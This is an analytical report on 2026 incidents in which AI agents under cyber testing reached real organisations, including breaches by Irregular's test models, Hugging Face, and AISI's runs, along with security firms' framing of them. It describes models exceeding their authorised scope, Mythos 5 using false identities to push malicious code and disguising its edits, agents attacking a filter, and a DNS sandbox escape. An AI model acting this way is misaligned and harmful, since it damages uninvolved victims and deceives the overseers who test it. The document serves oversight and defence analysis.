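The developers' accounts support the point that the models did not escape a sandbox, because they used a connection that was already open. The models' techniques were basic, as Anthropic also said, but Mythos 5 showed a good deal of planning and persistence in pursuing a PyPI account, so whether the actions were sophisticated depends on the definition.

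On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that he had asked Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was ongoing and the company couldn't go into further details. But Irregular already knew of at least one more affected client, Google. When Google's case became public in September, Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July.

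Confidentiality was a fair reason not to name Google, but a weaker reason not to say that there were other cases. Still, Irregular has so few clients that even confirming other cases would have led reporters to guess which clients were involved.

### The August post

Later that month Irregular published a longer account. It said it had timed the post "to follow public comments from all relevant customers", but Google's confirmation was still weeks away. Further down, the post accurately refers to only "some of the relevant parties" completing their disclosures. A reader who relied on the first statement would have concluded that no more clients would come forward.

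Irregular also said that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that the disclosures did not describe "materially separate incidents". But Anthropic had reported that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular's post covers only the matching name in detail and doesn't explain the PyPI attack or the scan of 9,000 targets.

*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, an article in The Record, which is owned by the security company Recorded Future, reports criticism of the post from several specialists. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He was right, because each company whose database a model entered is a separate victim, even if the same wrong setting let the model out each time.

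Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name. It blamed human oversight, said the real domain was not widely known, and pointed out that people register new domains after a test is designed. The first two can both be true, since a quick check could easily miss an obscure website. The third matters more for prevention. If the domain already existed when Irregular wrote the test, typing the name into a browser would probably have revealed it. If someone registered it later, Irregular would have needed to repeat the check before each run.

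Irregular argued that the incidents were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, and monitoring software flags the legitimate ones too. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, replied that a testing firm should have solved this before selling its services. Traffic to outside addresses was a much easier signal to look for, because any such traffic in a test that is supposed to be offline means something is wrong. Anthropic listed checks of this kind among the measures that could have prevented the breaches, and accepted that it should have done more itself.

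The post says that the affected third parties had been notified, so The Record's complaint that Irregular hadn't said whether they had been was mistaken.

### Lahav's account in November

In August, Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, published *The End-State Fallacy*, a long essay about AI security in general. It argues that AI is currently increasing attackers' capabilities faster than defenders' capacity. This is apparently the 11,000-word post that, according to Bloomberg, left out the technical details of what had gone wrong.

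He spoke more directly at a Bloomberg event in London on 3 November, saying that Irregular hadn't set up the "isolation guards" as intended for these tests and that the models had not subverted any safeguards. Bloomberg summarised his explanation as human error and time pressure. His account matches what OpenAI and Meta had said three months earlier, and puts more of the blame on Irregular than the August post did, which emphasised an obscure domain and inadequate monitoring tools.

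Time pressure is a plausible cause, since Irregular usually has two or three days to complete a round of tests. It could explain why an engineer forgot a setting, but it is less convincing as the reason a fault affected several clients' tests and went unnoticed from April to July.

Lahav also called the fix "very straightforward" and said that Irregular had made it "during the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day Irregular learned of the problem, because some of the breaches were more than two months old by then. Anthropic identified all three incidents on Friday 24 July but didn't tell Irregular until the following Monday. If Irregular was running the same tests for other clients that weekend, the connection was presumably still open.

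An easy fix doesn't reflect well on the firm either, because a setting that takes less than a day to correct would have taken little time to check.

### How rare were the incidents?

In its August post, Irregular said that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The risk in a single run is small, but Irregular runs thousands of simulations before each release, so the chance of at least one incident is much higher.

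If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one incident in n runs would be:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This comes to about 39 per cent for 5,000 runs and about 86 per cent for 20,000. A firm that tests models for several developers could reach 20,000 runs within a few releases. Irregular's figure is therefore compatible with a fault that was likely to harm someone.

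As a rough check, Anthropic's review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, which is well within Irregular's limit. At that rate, the chance of at least one incident would still be about 19 per cent in 5,000 runs and 57 per cent in 20,000.

But some of the 141,006 runs may not have been Irregular's, because Anthropic also uses other tests and counted every cyber evaluation run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. If fewer than 60,000 of the runs were Irregular's, six affected runs would exceed Irregular's limit of 1 in 10,000. If only a tenth were, the rate for Claude would be about 1 in 2,350, more than four times that limit. Neither company has said how many of the runs were Irregular's. Irregular also didn't define an advanced simulation or explain whether four runs against the same company count as one incident or four.

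The average incident rate across all simulations can also hide a much higher rate in the faulty ones. Suppose that one run in every 100 used a scenario with a real company's name and an open connection, and that all the incidents happened in those runs. An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 would then mean that 1 in 100 runs of that scenario attacked the real company.

Incidents that share a cause also aren't independent and come in clusters, as when four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same organisation. For a given average rate, clustering makes a batch of tests with no incidents more likely, so the figures of 39 and 86 per cent are probably too high. It also makes a batch with one incident more likely to have others.

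### Did the case reveal anything notable about the models?

Irregular said the incident showed nothing particularly notable about the "capabilities or behavior" of any specific model, because the company in the matching-name scenario was an easy target for most leading models.

Someone who already knew how the models performed in hacking tests would have learned little about their skill from the break-ins. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and systems that required no login, OpenAI's used what appeared to be a basic vulnerability, and Google's guessed a password. None of them needed a zero-day.

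But if such ability is common, keeping one exceptional model off the market wouldn't remove the danger to a poorly defended company. Any leading model with its safeguards off and an internet connection might have done the same. The victims may not notice, either. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion.

Anthropic said the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour. This limits what the incidents imply about ordinary customers' use of Claude, but not about attackers who get around the safeguards.

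Irregular's account is less convincing about the models' behaviour, because a target's weak security explains why an attack succeeded but not why a model attempted it. Irregular had given the models internal addresses for the simulated company, and in the vast majority of runs they kept to those addresses. In a few runs they looked elsewhere, apparently when they had trouble reaching the target. The models also responded differently across the three incidents to signs that the systems were real. A developer would want to know about these differences before releasing a model.

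Frenkel reports in *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* that Lahav himself told the New York Times in August that the models had compounded Irregular's error by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. "The AI models are getting really good," he told her. By November he was again stressing the configuration error. The two explanations are compatible, because the error gave the models an open connection and their persistence determined how far they went with it. But Irregular's post gave readers only the configuration error, which is the less alarming explanation.

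Frenkel's article also treats the Hugging Face attack as one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI ran that test itself and described the Irregular case as separate.

### A test with internet access on purpose

The UK's AISI had a related incident in late July while comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

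AISI's *Incident Report* gives the count that Irregular's post lacked. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

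One agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and it left behind accounts and files that later agents found and used. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. Because the runs influenced one another, they don't reliably measure how often each model would misbehave by itself.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, or roughly 800 times Irregular's limit of 1 in 10,000. Most of that gap probably comes from how the tests were set up. AISI's agents all had internet access, and AISI counted actions such as opening accounts on outside services as well as successful break-ins. The task was also hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt made it appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. Even so, the comparison shows that Irregular's figure is a poor guide to the next test,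 which may use a harder task or allow more access.

AISI's case is also harder to explain by agents mistakenly believing they were offline, because its agents knew they had internet access. One adopted false identities to influence the people it was dealing with. AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and described the evidence so far as mixed.

Anthropic had suggested that Claude probably wouldn't have gone online in Irregular's tests if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. AISI's experience casts some doubt on this, because Mythos 5 went outside its targets even though AISI's prompt was clearer about scope than Anthropic's had been. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But it didn't say what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet,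 so a fuller instruction might have worked better.

AISI's security staff noticed the problem on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They contained it within about an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The test started four days after OpenAI announced that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked Hugging Face. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough.

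### Should agents under test have internet access?

Irregular and AISI both think that some tests need internet access. Real attackers look up their targets, read about published flaws and download tools. If an agent fails a test only because it couldn't download a known exploit, the tester may conclude that the model is safe to release, even though a criminal with an ordinary internet connection could use it to carry out the attack. Irregular argued that without controlled access, tests simulate threats less realistically and are less useful for preventing misuse after release.

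Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that making sure models can't reach the internet during a test is a matter of "basic control measures". This criticism applies directly to Irregular's tests, because the developers had understood them to be offline and had told their models so. The value of realistic access doesn't justify access that nobody meant to provide. The August post made it easy to confuse intended and accidental access, because it argued for controlled access while explaining an accident.

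His criticism doesn't settle whether to allow access when it would make a test more informative. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the rival testing firm Gray Swan, thought that even a tester who followed every existing best practice would probably need new ones. AISI thought carefully before allowing access, and its agents still targeted real people.

Live access is also harder to justify for some tasks than for others. An agent that only needs hacking tools can use copies installed beforehand, and one that has to research a company's staff can search simulated web pages. Preparing these takes time, which testers on a tight deadline may not have. Live access is easiest to justify when the tester can't reproduce what the agent needs, for example when the test measures how well a model finds recent information about a flaw.

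Both organisations have become more cautious. In August, an unnamed person told Semafor that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in each case instead of allowing it by default. In November, Lahav still argued that controlled access may be the best way to test some models.

"Controlled" usually means that the agent can reach only a short list of outside services, or that a filter inspects its traffic. Such limits would probably have stopped the Irregular breaches, in which the models used an open connection. They are less certain to stop a model that attacks the filter itself, as OpenAI's agents attacked the package server between them and the internet.

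## How do security firms describe the risk to customers and the public?

Security firms described the Hugging Face incident in three main ways. Some called it a leap in what attackers can do, some called it a failure by OpenAI to control its own agents, and some called it a familiar kind of intrusion carried out faster. Each description fits some of the facts, and several firms used more than one. The descriptions lead to different advice, and a firm's advice often matches something it sells.

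| Description | Main danger to a customer | What the customer should do |
|---|---|---|
| A leap in attackers' ability | Criminals will get agents as capable as OpenAI's and use them to do damage | Use AI to find weaknesses first and to respond without waiting for a person |
| A failure of control by the operator | The customer's own agents go beyond their task | Limit what each agent can reach, require approval for risky actions and monitor what it does |
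| A familiar intrusion carried out faster | Attackers exploit old weaknesses sooner | Remove unnecessary access, protect credentials, patch faster and rehearse the response |

### CrowdStrike's keynote

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, argued at the firm's Fal.Con conference in Las Vegas on 1 September 2026 that attackers had become much more capable. He called the incident a "watershed moment in security", according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO*. According to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026), he said that advanced hacking used to be scarce because only states could pay for the talent, tools, infrastructure and patience it required, and that agents had ended this scarcity. Neither article mentions that CrowdStrike had advised OpenAI on the incident.

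Kurtz said Hugging Face "was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense". The public evidence mostly supports him, since the agents had enough access to do far more damage but were mainly trying to learn about a test. Kurtz also said that intent had stopped the attack, which isn't quite right. Hugging Face's defences were slow, but the company cut the agents off on 13 July.

His claim that every attacker now has the capabilities of a nation-state goes well beyond the evidence. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, and without the usual filters. CrowdStrike's own findings suggest that some state-linked groups are still ahead. In its August report on real attackers, CrowdStrike (2026) singled out two China-linked groups for attacking within 24 hours of a flaw's disclosure, faster than most of the other exploitation it observed.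 Spies also usually need to stay hidden, whereas the Hugging Face agents were noisy and most of their recorded actions achieved nothing.

The claim that AI is narrowing the gap is easier to defend. In February, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that attackers who use AI had increased their activity by 89 per cent in a year. At Fal.Con, Adam Meyers, who leads the firm's work on adversaries, described an attack in which language models issued more than 1,100 commands within minutes (Underhill, *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026*, 2026). The data behind both claims are private to CrowdStrike. In its February announcement, the firm also didn't say how many attacks the 89 per cent rise represents or how much the AI helped.

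### Is "breakout time" over?

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system it enters to others on the same network. CrowdStrike publishes an average every year, and customers can use it to judge how fast they need to react. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. A team that can isolate a hacked machine in 20 minutes would stop the average intruder from spreading, but not the fastest one. (CRN's version of the speech gives the record as 27 minutes, apparently by mistake.)

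Kurtz gave the earlier averages as 62 and 48 minutes. CrowdStrike described the latest change, from 48 minutes to 29, as a 65 per cent increase in speed, which is equivalent to a fall of about 40 per cent in the time.

In his keynote, Kurtz said breakout time was "over" because attacks now happen at "inference speed", the speed at which a model produces its output. CRN quotes no 2026 average in support, and Kurtz said he didn't know which measure would replace breakout time in next year's report. If average breakout time fell again by the same proportion, it would be about 18 minutes, which is still enough time for an automated system to act. Meyers had called breakout time the "clearest signal" of how intrusions had changed, and he was still quoting the 2025 figures at the same conference.

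The Hugging Face incident is also a poor example of an attack that leaves defenders no time. The agents took about eight hours to get from their first command on Hugging Face's servers to administrator-level access to a cluster. This isn't their breakout time, since they may have reached a second machine much sooner, but the defenders had hours to limit the damage. Kurtz himself said that Hugging Face lost time because its security system detected the activity but didn't raise enough alarms to page the administrators. Better alerting might have helped the defenders as much as a more capable model.

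### SafeMind

Kurtz said the real lesson was that the attackers had frontier AI (the most capable models) and the defenders didn't. Good public evidence supports part of this, since commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's responders. But Hugging Face had used language models to detect the intrusion, and it used an open-weight model to investigate.

Hugging Face couldn't get enough help from frontier AI when it needed it, but other defenders had much better access. CrowdStrike had belonged to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes since April, and said in a post before the conference that it worked with the world's leading AI providers. The day after the keynote, CrowdStrike announced that it would use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber to assess customers' exposure to AI attacks.

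CrowdStrike's answer was SafeMind, which Kurtz launched in the keynote. According to CrowdStrike (2026), it consists of two models and the software that runs them. Red Tempest looks for ways to attack an organisation, and Blue Solano tries to block them. They work against each other in a digital replica of the customer's systems, so Red Tempest can attack without damaging the real ones. CrowdStrike built the models on Nvidia's open Nemotron models and trained them on data from its customers' computers, its threat intelligence and fifteen years of incident response.

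Kurtz called these the first frontier models built for defenders, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4-Cyber for defensive work in April. CrowdStrike can fairly say, though, that its training data are unusual. It is unclear whether SafeMind performs at the level of frontier models. CrowdStrike claimed a 29 per cent higher detection rate than leading models, six times faster repair and 99 per cent lower costs. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike builds security frontier models with Nvidia and opens an AI lab* (2026) pointed out that CrowdStrike didn't name the models it had compared or explain its method.

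Without those details, a customer can't interpret even the detection figure. If a rival model caught 100 of 200 attacks, a 29 per cent improvement would mean SafeMind caught 129, or 158 if CrowdStrike meant percentage points. SafeMind might also have caught more attacks by raising more false alarms, but the announcement doesn't include its false-alarm rate.

SafeMind's first commercial product is narrower than the keynote suggested. CrowdStrike's *AI Security and Safety* describes it as an assessment service in which Red Tempest can search a customer's applications for vulnerabilities. Futurum Group's *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution* reports that CrowdStrike is holding the models back from broad release because of concerns about guardrails. This is a reasonable precaution with a model trained to attack networks, but it means that CrowdStrike, like OpenAI and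 Anthropic, decides which defenders get its models. SafeMind may therefore not help the next company that needs such a model in an emergency.

### Unit 42's ten-hour intrusion

A case handled by Unit 42, the threat-intelligence and incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, supports the idea of a leap in attackers' ability better than the Hugging Face incident does, because the attacker was a criminal demanding a ransom. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, told reporters on 26 August that AI agents in that case had done in ten hours what would have taken people a couple of weeks.

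Reports of the case differ on what the attacker used. IT Brew quoted Rubin as saying that the attacker exploited 50 vulnerabilities and attack paths, including zero-days. CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* referred to 50 applications and other weaknesses. In its later write-up, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Unit 42 instead counted more than 50 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and said the attacker hadn't needed a novel zero-day.

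These counts aren't interchangeable, because an intruder can use many techniques against a company with few weaknesses. Searching files for passwords, for example, is a technique that doesn't require a software flaw. The write-up is probably the most reliable version, since Unit 42 had more time to check it and had no commercial reason to make the attack sound less sophisticated.

The attacker came in through a public connection point for software, and agents mapped the network and searched code repositories for passwords. The attacker used these passwords to take over the system that stored the company's secrets and obtain keys to its cloud accounts, including its AI services. The attacker then used those services for further work at the company's expense. At the attacker's direction, the agents left an 80-page report on dozens of weaknesses they had exploited. The report suggests the company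 had many weaknesses, but agents can overstate their findings, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

Unit 42 opened its account by saying that the attacker had used AI to breach the network "autonomously". It later explained that a person had set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. That would put the case at Level 4 of Recorded Future's five-level scale, where a person is still involved. Sherrod DeGrippo, who leads Unit 42's threat intelligence, told reporters that attackers were using AI at every stage, but that fully agentic attacks were not yet happening.

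The comparison with human hackers also depends on what Rubin meant by a couple of weeks. The agents would be about 34 times as fast if the work took people two weeks around the clock (336 hours), and eight times as fast if it took ten eight-hour working days (80 hours). Unit 42 didn't explain how it made the estimate.

Most of the evidence is private, because Unit 42 did not name the victim or the models. Unit 42 learned about the AI partly from the attacker, who mentioned it during negotiations and had a reason to seem formidable. But investigators also found calls to several models at once, notes passed between agents and scripts that looked AI-generated. These findings make it likely that AI agents carried out much of the attack.

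In May, Palo Alto Networks warned that attackers would begin exploiting vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed within three to five months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The ten-hour intrusion came to light within that period, so the forecast deserves some credit. But the company was judging its own forecast by its own case, and one intrusion doesn't show how common such attacks are.

Unit 42 sells a service for this kind of threat, Frontier AI Defense. It advised companies to automate their response so that they can revoke credentials and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. It also recommended requiring several people to approve changes to important code. A similar control had worked in this case, when rules protecting the company's code stopped the attacker from planting backdoors.

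### A failure of control

Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, agreed with Kurtz that the agents' ability to choose and connect the steps of a long attack was a real advance, but it was more concerned about how OpenAI had run the test. It argued that because the models' safeguards were off, OpenAI should have relied more on other controls, such as strict isolation, separate credentials and automatic shutdown.

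This argument rests on public evidence, and OpenAI's own account of the warning signs it missed makes it stronger.

Recorded Future then applied the same lesson to any company that uses agents. An agent told to resolve a customer's issue might open restricted records or accept contract terms, and the company could be legally responsible. The firm advised companies to give each agent its own identity and narrow permissions, and to require approval for actions such as payments or changes to live systems. It also advised them to monitor the tools and credentials an agent uses, as well as its final answers.

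That is good advice, but the incident supports it less strongly than it supports the criticism of OpenAI. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggested that its released models, with their usual instructions and software, were far less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI sells agents, so it has a reason to be reassuring, and a small risk per task can still matter to a company that runs millions of tasks. But Recorded Future gave only hypothetical examples of business agents going wrong.

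Blaming OpenAI's controls also doesn't help a company like Hugging Face, which had no control over the agents. Recorded Future therefore recommended faster, automated defences as well. In its series "AI Hype vs. Reality", it claimed that any exposed flaw "may now have disastrous consequences". That claim is sweeping, given that most of the agents' attempts in the Hugging Face case failed.

Recorded Future raised a more unusual concern, that companies relying on AI for defence could suddenly lose access to the model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department temporarily applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which required limits on foreign nationals' access. Recorded Future expects governments and developers to restrict the most advanced models while slightly weaker open-weight models remain widely available. A company would then need a fallback for its own AI tools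 and couldn't assume that attackers lacked good tools.

CrowdStrike also sells a product for the control problem, Falcon Guardian, which it launched on the day of the keynote (CrowdStrike, 2026). It finds the agents running on a customer's computers, blocks unauthorised ones and monitors the rest. Kurtz argued that governance alone "can't stop an agent already in motion". He is right if governance means written policies, but Recorded Future had also called for live monitoring and automatic shutdown, so the two firms' practical advice differs less than their descriptions of the incident do.

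### A familiar intrusion carried out faster

In the Guardian announcement, Kurtz also said that "AI hasn't changed the attack, it has changed its speed". That is hard to reconcile with his keynote the same day, where he said agents had wiped out the differences between amateur hackers and nation-states. Both statements can be partly true if agents use old techniques but make them available to more people. A customer would still want to know whether speed or wider access matters more, because a company can prepare for faster versions of known attacks mainly by improving the defences it already has.

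Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, McKerchar of Sophos, which sells security software and monitoring, called the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story" in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, although he also thought it had proved that AI could carry out an intrusion from start to finish. He said the agents had exploited flaws and reused stolen credentials much as people do, which the public record supports, so he advised companies to expose fewer systems to the internet, protect identities and block common methods of exploitation.

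McKerchar also said that the attack was loud and that existing detections had caught it. Kurtz cited the same attack as evidence that detection had failed. Each described part of what happened, since Hugging Face detected the agents, but only after they had gained extensive access.

McKerchar has weaker support for his claim that stealth will be difficult for AI. He argues that models have little public material on it to learn from and that their training doesn't reward it, but he cites no test of this. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Sophos's own analysts had found an attacker using a dozen agents, which produced nearly 80 modules in days, to test ways of evading security software. Most of the evidence for that case is private to Sophos, but the case suggests that attackers are already working on stealth.

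The SANS Internet Storm Center, part of an organisation that sells security training, was more sceptical and advised readers to treat OpenAI's July disclosure as marketing until someone corroborated it. That was sensible at the time, but METR and Redwood have since confirmed the core of the story from the agents' records. SANS also gave a useful warning to companies that run agents in a sandbox. Earlier in 2026, the security firm Check Point showed that ChatGPT's sandbox blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. Check Point used these to send data out and commands in. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February, and there was no evidence of abuse.

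Calling an attack familiar can make it sound less dangerous than it is. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* agrees that the agents invented nothing new, but argues that trial and error takes them much less effort. As an illustration, if each attempt has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of working, a human hacker who tries five ways in has about a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while an agent that tries five hundred has about a 92 per cent chance. A company that notices the early failures can block later attempts, though. Kaspersky sells security software, but it has a good reason to tell companies to re-examine weaknesses they had dismissed as impractical to exploit.

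### What a commercial interest does and doesn't show

All these organisations sell software, intelligence or training that fits their advice. That doesn't make the advice wrong. A firm may have built products to control agents because it already believed agents were dangerous, and security firms also see attacks that nobody else sees.

A security vendor's commercial interest affects how much a reader should learn from its warning alone. Suppose a vendor would issue a warning 95 per cent of the time when a danger was real and 80 per cent of the time when it wasn't. A reader who thought the danger 50 per cent likely should raise that to only about 54 per cent after hearing the warning. If a source with nothing to sell would warn 90 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 10 per cent when it wasn't, its warning should raise the same reader's estimate to 90 per cent. The vendor's warning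 is weak evidence, but it isn't a reason to think the danger less likely.

A reader can learn much more from the evidence a firm offers. Other people's accounts confirm Kurtz's point about the agents' intent. His claim that breakout time is over is much weaker because he gave no 2026 data to support it, though CrowdStrike could have. Unit 42's case falls in between because it described the attack in some detail, but outsiders can't check that description.

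Statements that don't help the speaker's sales deserve extra weight. DeGrippo's admission that fully agentic attacks hadn't arrived is one example. According to Underhill, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Fal.Con audience that the industry should reassure people instead of feeding predictions of an AI catastrophe. But Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on and benefits if people feel comfortable using AI, so his reassurance needs as much checking as Kurtz's warnings.

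Even an honest firm can get a distorted picture from its work. Companies call Unit 42 after serious breaches, so its investigators see few of the attacks that failed early. They can describe what a successful AI-assisted attack looks like, but they can't tell from their caseload how often such attacks succeed.

### The August letter

On 27 August, the day after publishing its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI released *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter supported by more than 100 organisations. The letter warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months", and that hospitals and water treatment plants are among those at risk. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised it as a warning that organisations had only months to prepare.

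SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Many of the signatories sell AI security products. But the letter wasn't only a sales pitch, because Mastercard, Visa, Citigroup and Capital One, which mainly buy security, also signed it.

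The signatories made requests of four groups:

- Every organisation should treat cyber defence as an immediate leadership priority, fix its most dangerous weaknesses and check that the fixes work.
- Security companies should test defences continuously against the latest AI and help operators of critical infrastructure install protection.
- Governments should pay for defence where essential services can't afford it, share intelligence, and speed up the expansion of trusted-access programmes.
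- AI developers should provide access to models, funding and training, make agents traceable, and share what they learn about monitoring them.

These requests are mostly sensible, and much of the first request would also reduce the risk from human attackers. Some would also bring business to the signatories. For example, wider trusted access would mean more users for OpenAI's restricted models. Six days later, CrowdStrike announced an expanded partnership with OpenAI. In the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the letter's point that "status quo security" was no longer enough.

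The signatories cited no evidence for their timetable. SiliconANGLE supplied some, including an 18 August advisory in which three US agencies said attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers. The agencies have no product to sell, and their advisory supports the concern about water plants. But it describes current attacks and can't show how quickly they will spread.

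SiliconANGLE also cited CrowdStrike's August report, saying that attackers had picked up 88 per cent of newly public exploits within 48 hours. CrowdStrike had said that, among flaws with public sample code, 88 per cent of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of the code's release. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 exploits and attackers use 50 of them, 44 within 48 hours. CrowdStrike's figure would be 88 per cent, but attackers would have picked up only 4.4 per cent of the new exploits in that time. The correct figure is still a good reason to patch quickly.

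John Gallagher, a vice president at Viakoo, which secures industrial equipment and connected devices, doubted that defenders could move fast enough to benefit from AI. He told SiliconANGLE that repairs to industrial systems are "glacial", because operators must negotiate maintenance windows and a machine that fails to restart can be very costly. Viakoo sells help with slow repairs, but the delay is real, and finding more flaws won't shorten it. Gallagher also compared an AI developer that warns of disaster while releasing more capable models to an arsonist selling fire extinguishers.

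The letter contains no deadlines, spending pledges or measurable targets, though it suggests measuring progress by how many organisations are protected and how quickly attacks are contained. The signatories also don't propose slowing the release of more capable models, although that would give defenders more time.

They don't mention the developers' own incidents either. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations, yet the letter's requests to AI developers don't include keeping models away from other people's systems during testing. Google also signed the letter, although it had not yet told the public about Gemini's break-ins.

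## Were the breaches of 2026 a turning point?

By late November 2026, there was good evidence that agents could carry out long attacks without a person directing each step, and that criminals and spies had started using them this way. The agents relied almost entirely on familiar methods. Several governments reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks from late summer, but nobody had shown how much harm the AI had added.

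Calling the breaches of 2026 a turning point can mean at least four things: that agents did something technically new, that they acted without human direction, that attacks became much cheaper or faster, or that real attackers did more harm. People who disagree about 2026 often have different meanings in mind, so they can give opposite answers and both be right.

### Who saw a turning point, and why

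Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta before co-founding the start-up Abundant Security, expected people to remember the Hugging Face incident as "an inflection point in AI safety". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, he called the test itself normal and said the industry had run similar ones for years. But he said models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

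The record supports Saxe. An isolation mistake does little damage if the model is weak, but in 2026 such mistakes let models from four developers into other organisations' systems. However, Saxe was talking about the safety of AI development, so a hospital could agree with him without expecting more attacks from criminals.

Chris Krebs, who directed CISA during the first Trump administration, told Axios that security leaders at other organisations should warn their boards immediately and make sure they could spot an AI in their networks and shut it down fast (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*).

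The main reason for urgency was that criminals might soon have similar models. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told Axios that stripping the safeguards from an open model was trivial. Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future expected ransomware crews, intelligence agencies and even lone operators to have the capability soon, and warned against waiting for "the first criminal copycat".

Attackers were using agents before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July, so they weren't copying that breach. A criminal used an agent to run a ransomware attack in late June, and hackers used agents against Taiwan's government in the first days of July. These earlier attacks make July a poor date for the start of the danger, but they support Krebs's view that the danger went beyond developers' tests.

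Frank Teruel of Arkose Labs expected attackers to spend the next few months using agents to make their existing operations cheaper and faster, rather than trying new techniques. Government agencies described much the same thing in November.

In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton defended the incident's importance against people who dismissed it altogether. He disclosed in the piece that his fiancé works at Anthropic. In response to claims that the attack was a marketing stunt, he doubted that any publicity was worth showing customers a model that its maker couldn't control. To those who said that a model has no intentions, he replied that a company losing its data won't care whether the intruder is sentient.

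Both are good answers. Newton was less convincing when he suggested that the models had reached the "critical" cyber level in OpenAI's safety framework. That level requires working zero-day exploits in many well-defended critical systems, and a break-in at two AI companies doesn't show that the models can produce them.

### The case for a narrower reading

Alan Woodward, who also criticised Irregular's account of its tests, denied that OpenAI's agents had been "running amok". In his view, they had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. He thought their ability to combine several flaws and carry on into a live system stood out, but he didn't think they had invented a completely new way of hacking.

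Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the agents "rogue". He meant that they had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, and he didn't claim that they had developed malicious goals. Woodward used the word to mean rebellion, so the two men could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the agents were rogue. Hobbhahn was right that the agents went beyond what OpenAI intended, because its prompt had told them to use only the specified flaw and they attacked another company.

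Christopher Whyte, who studies cybersecurity and AI at Virginia Commonwealth University, gave both answers. He told VCU News that in one sense an AI had hacked a company on its own, because nobody had told it to. In another sense, people had supplied the objective, the tools and the computing power, and AI systems have for many years found unwanted ways to reach a goal. He was struck by how many of the intermediate steps the system had worked out by itself. Long attacks have traditionally needed scarce human expertise, and an agent that can get past obstacles reduces that need.

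Other specialists put more weight on OpenAI's poor isolation and monitoring. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised that OpenAI had only just added monitoring that considers an agent's whole sequence of actions, which he thought should be standard. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a threat-hunting manager at the security firm Forescout compared the incident to someone bypassing a firewall through a forgotten network connection. Security staff have dealt with that problem for decades, and the manager thought autonomous systems would create it faster and at greater scale.

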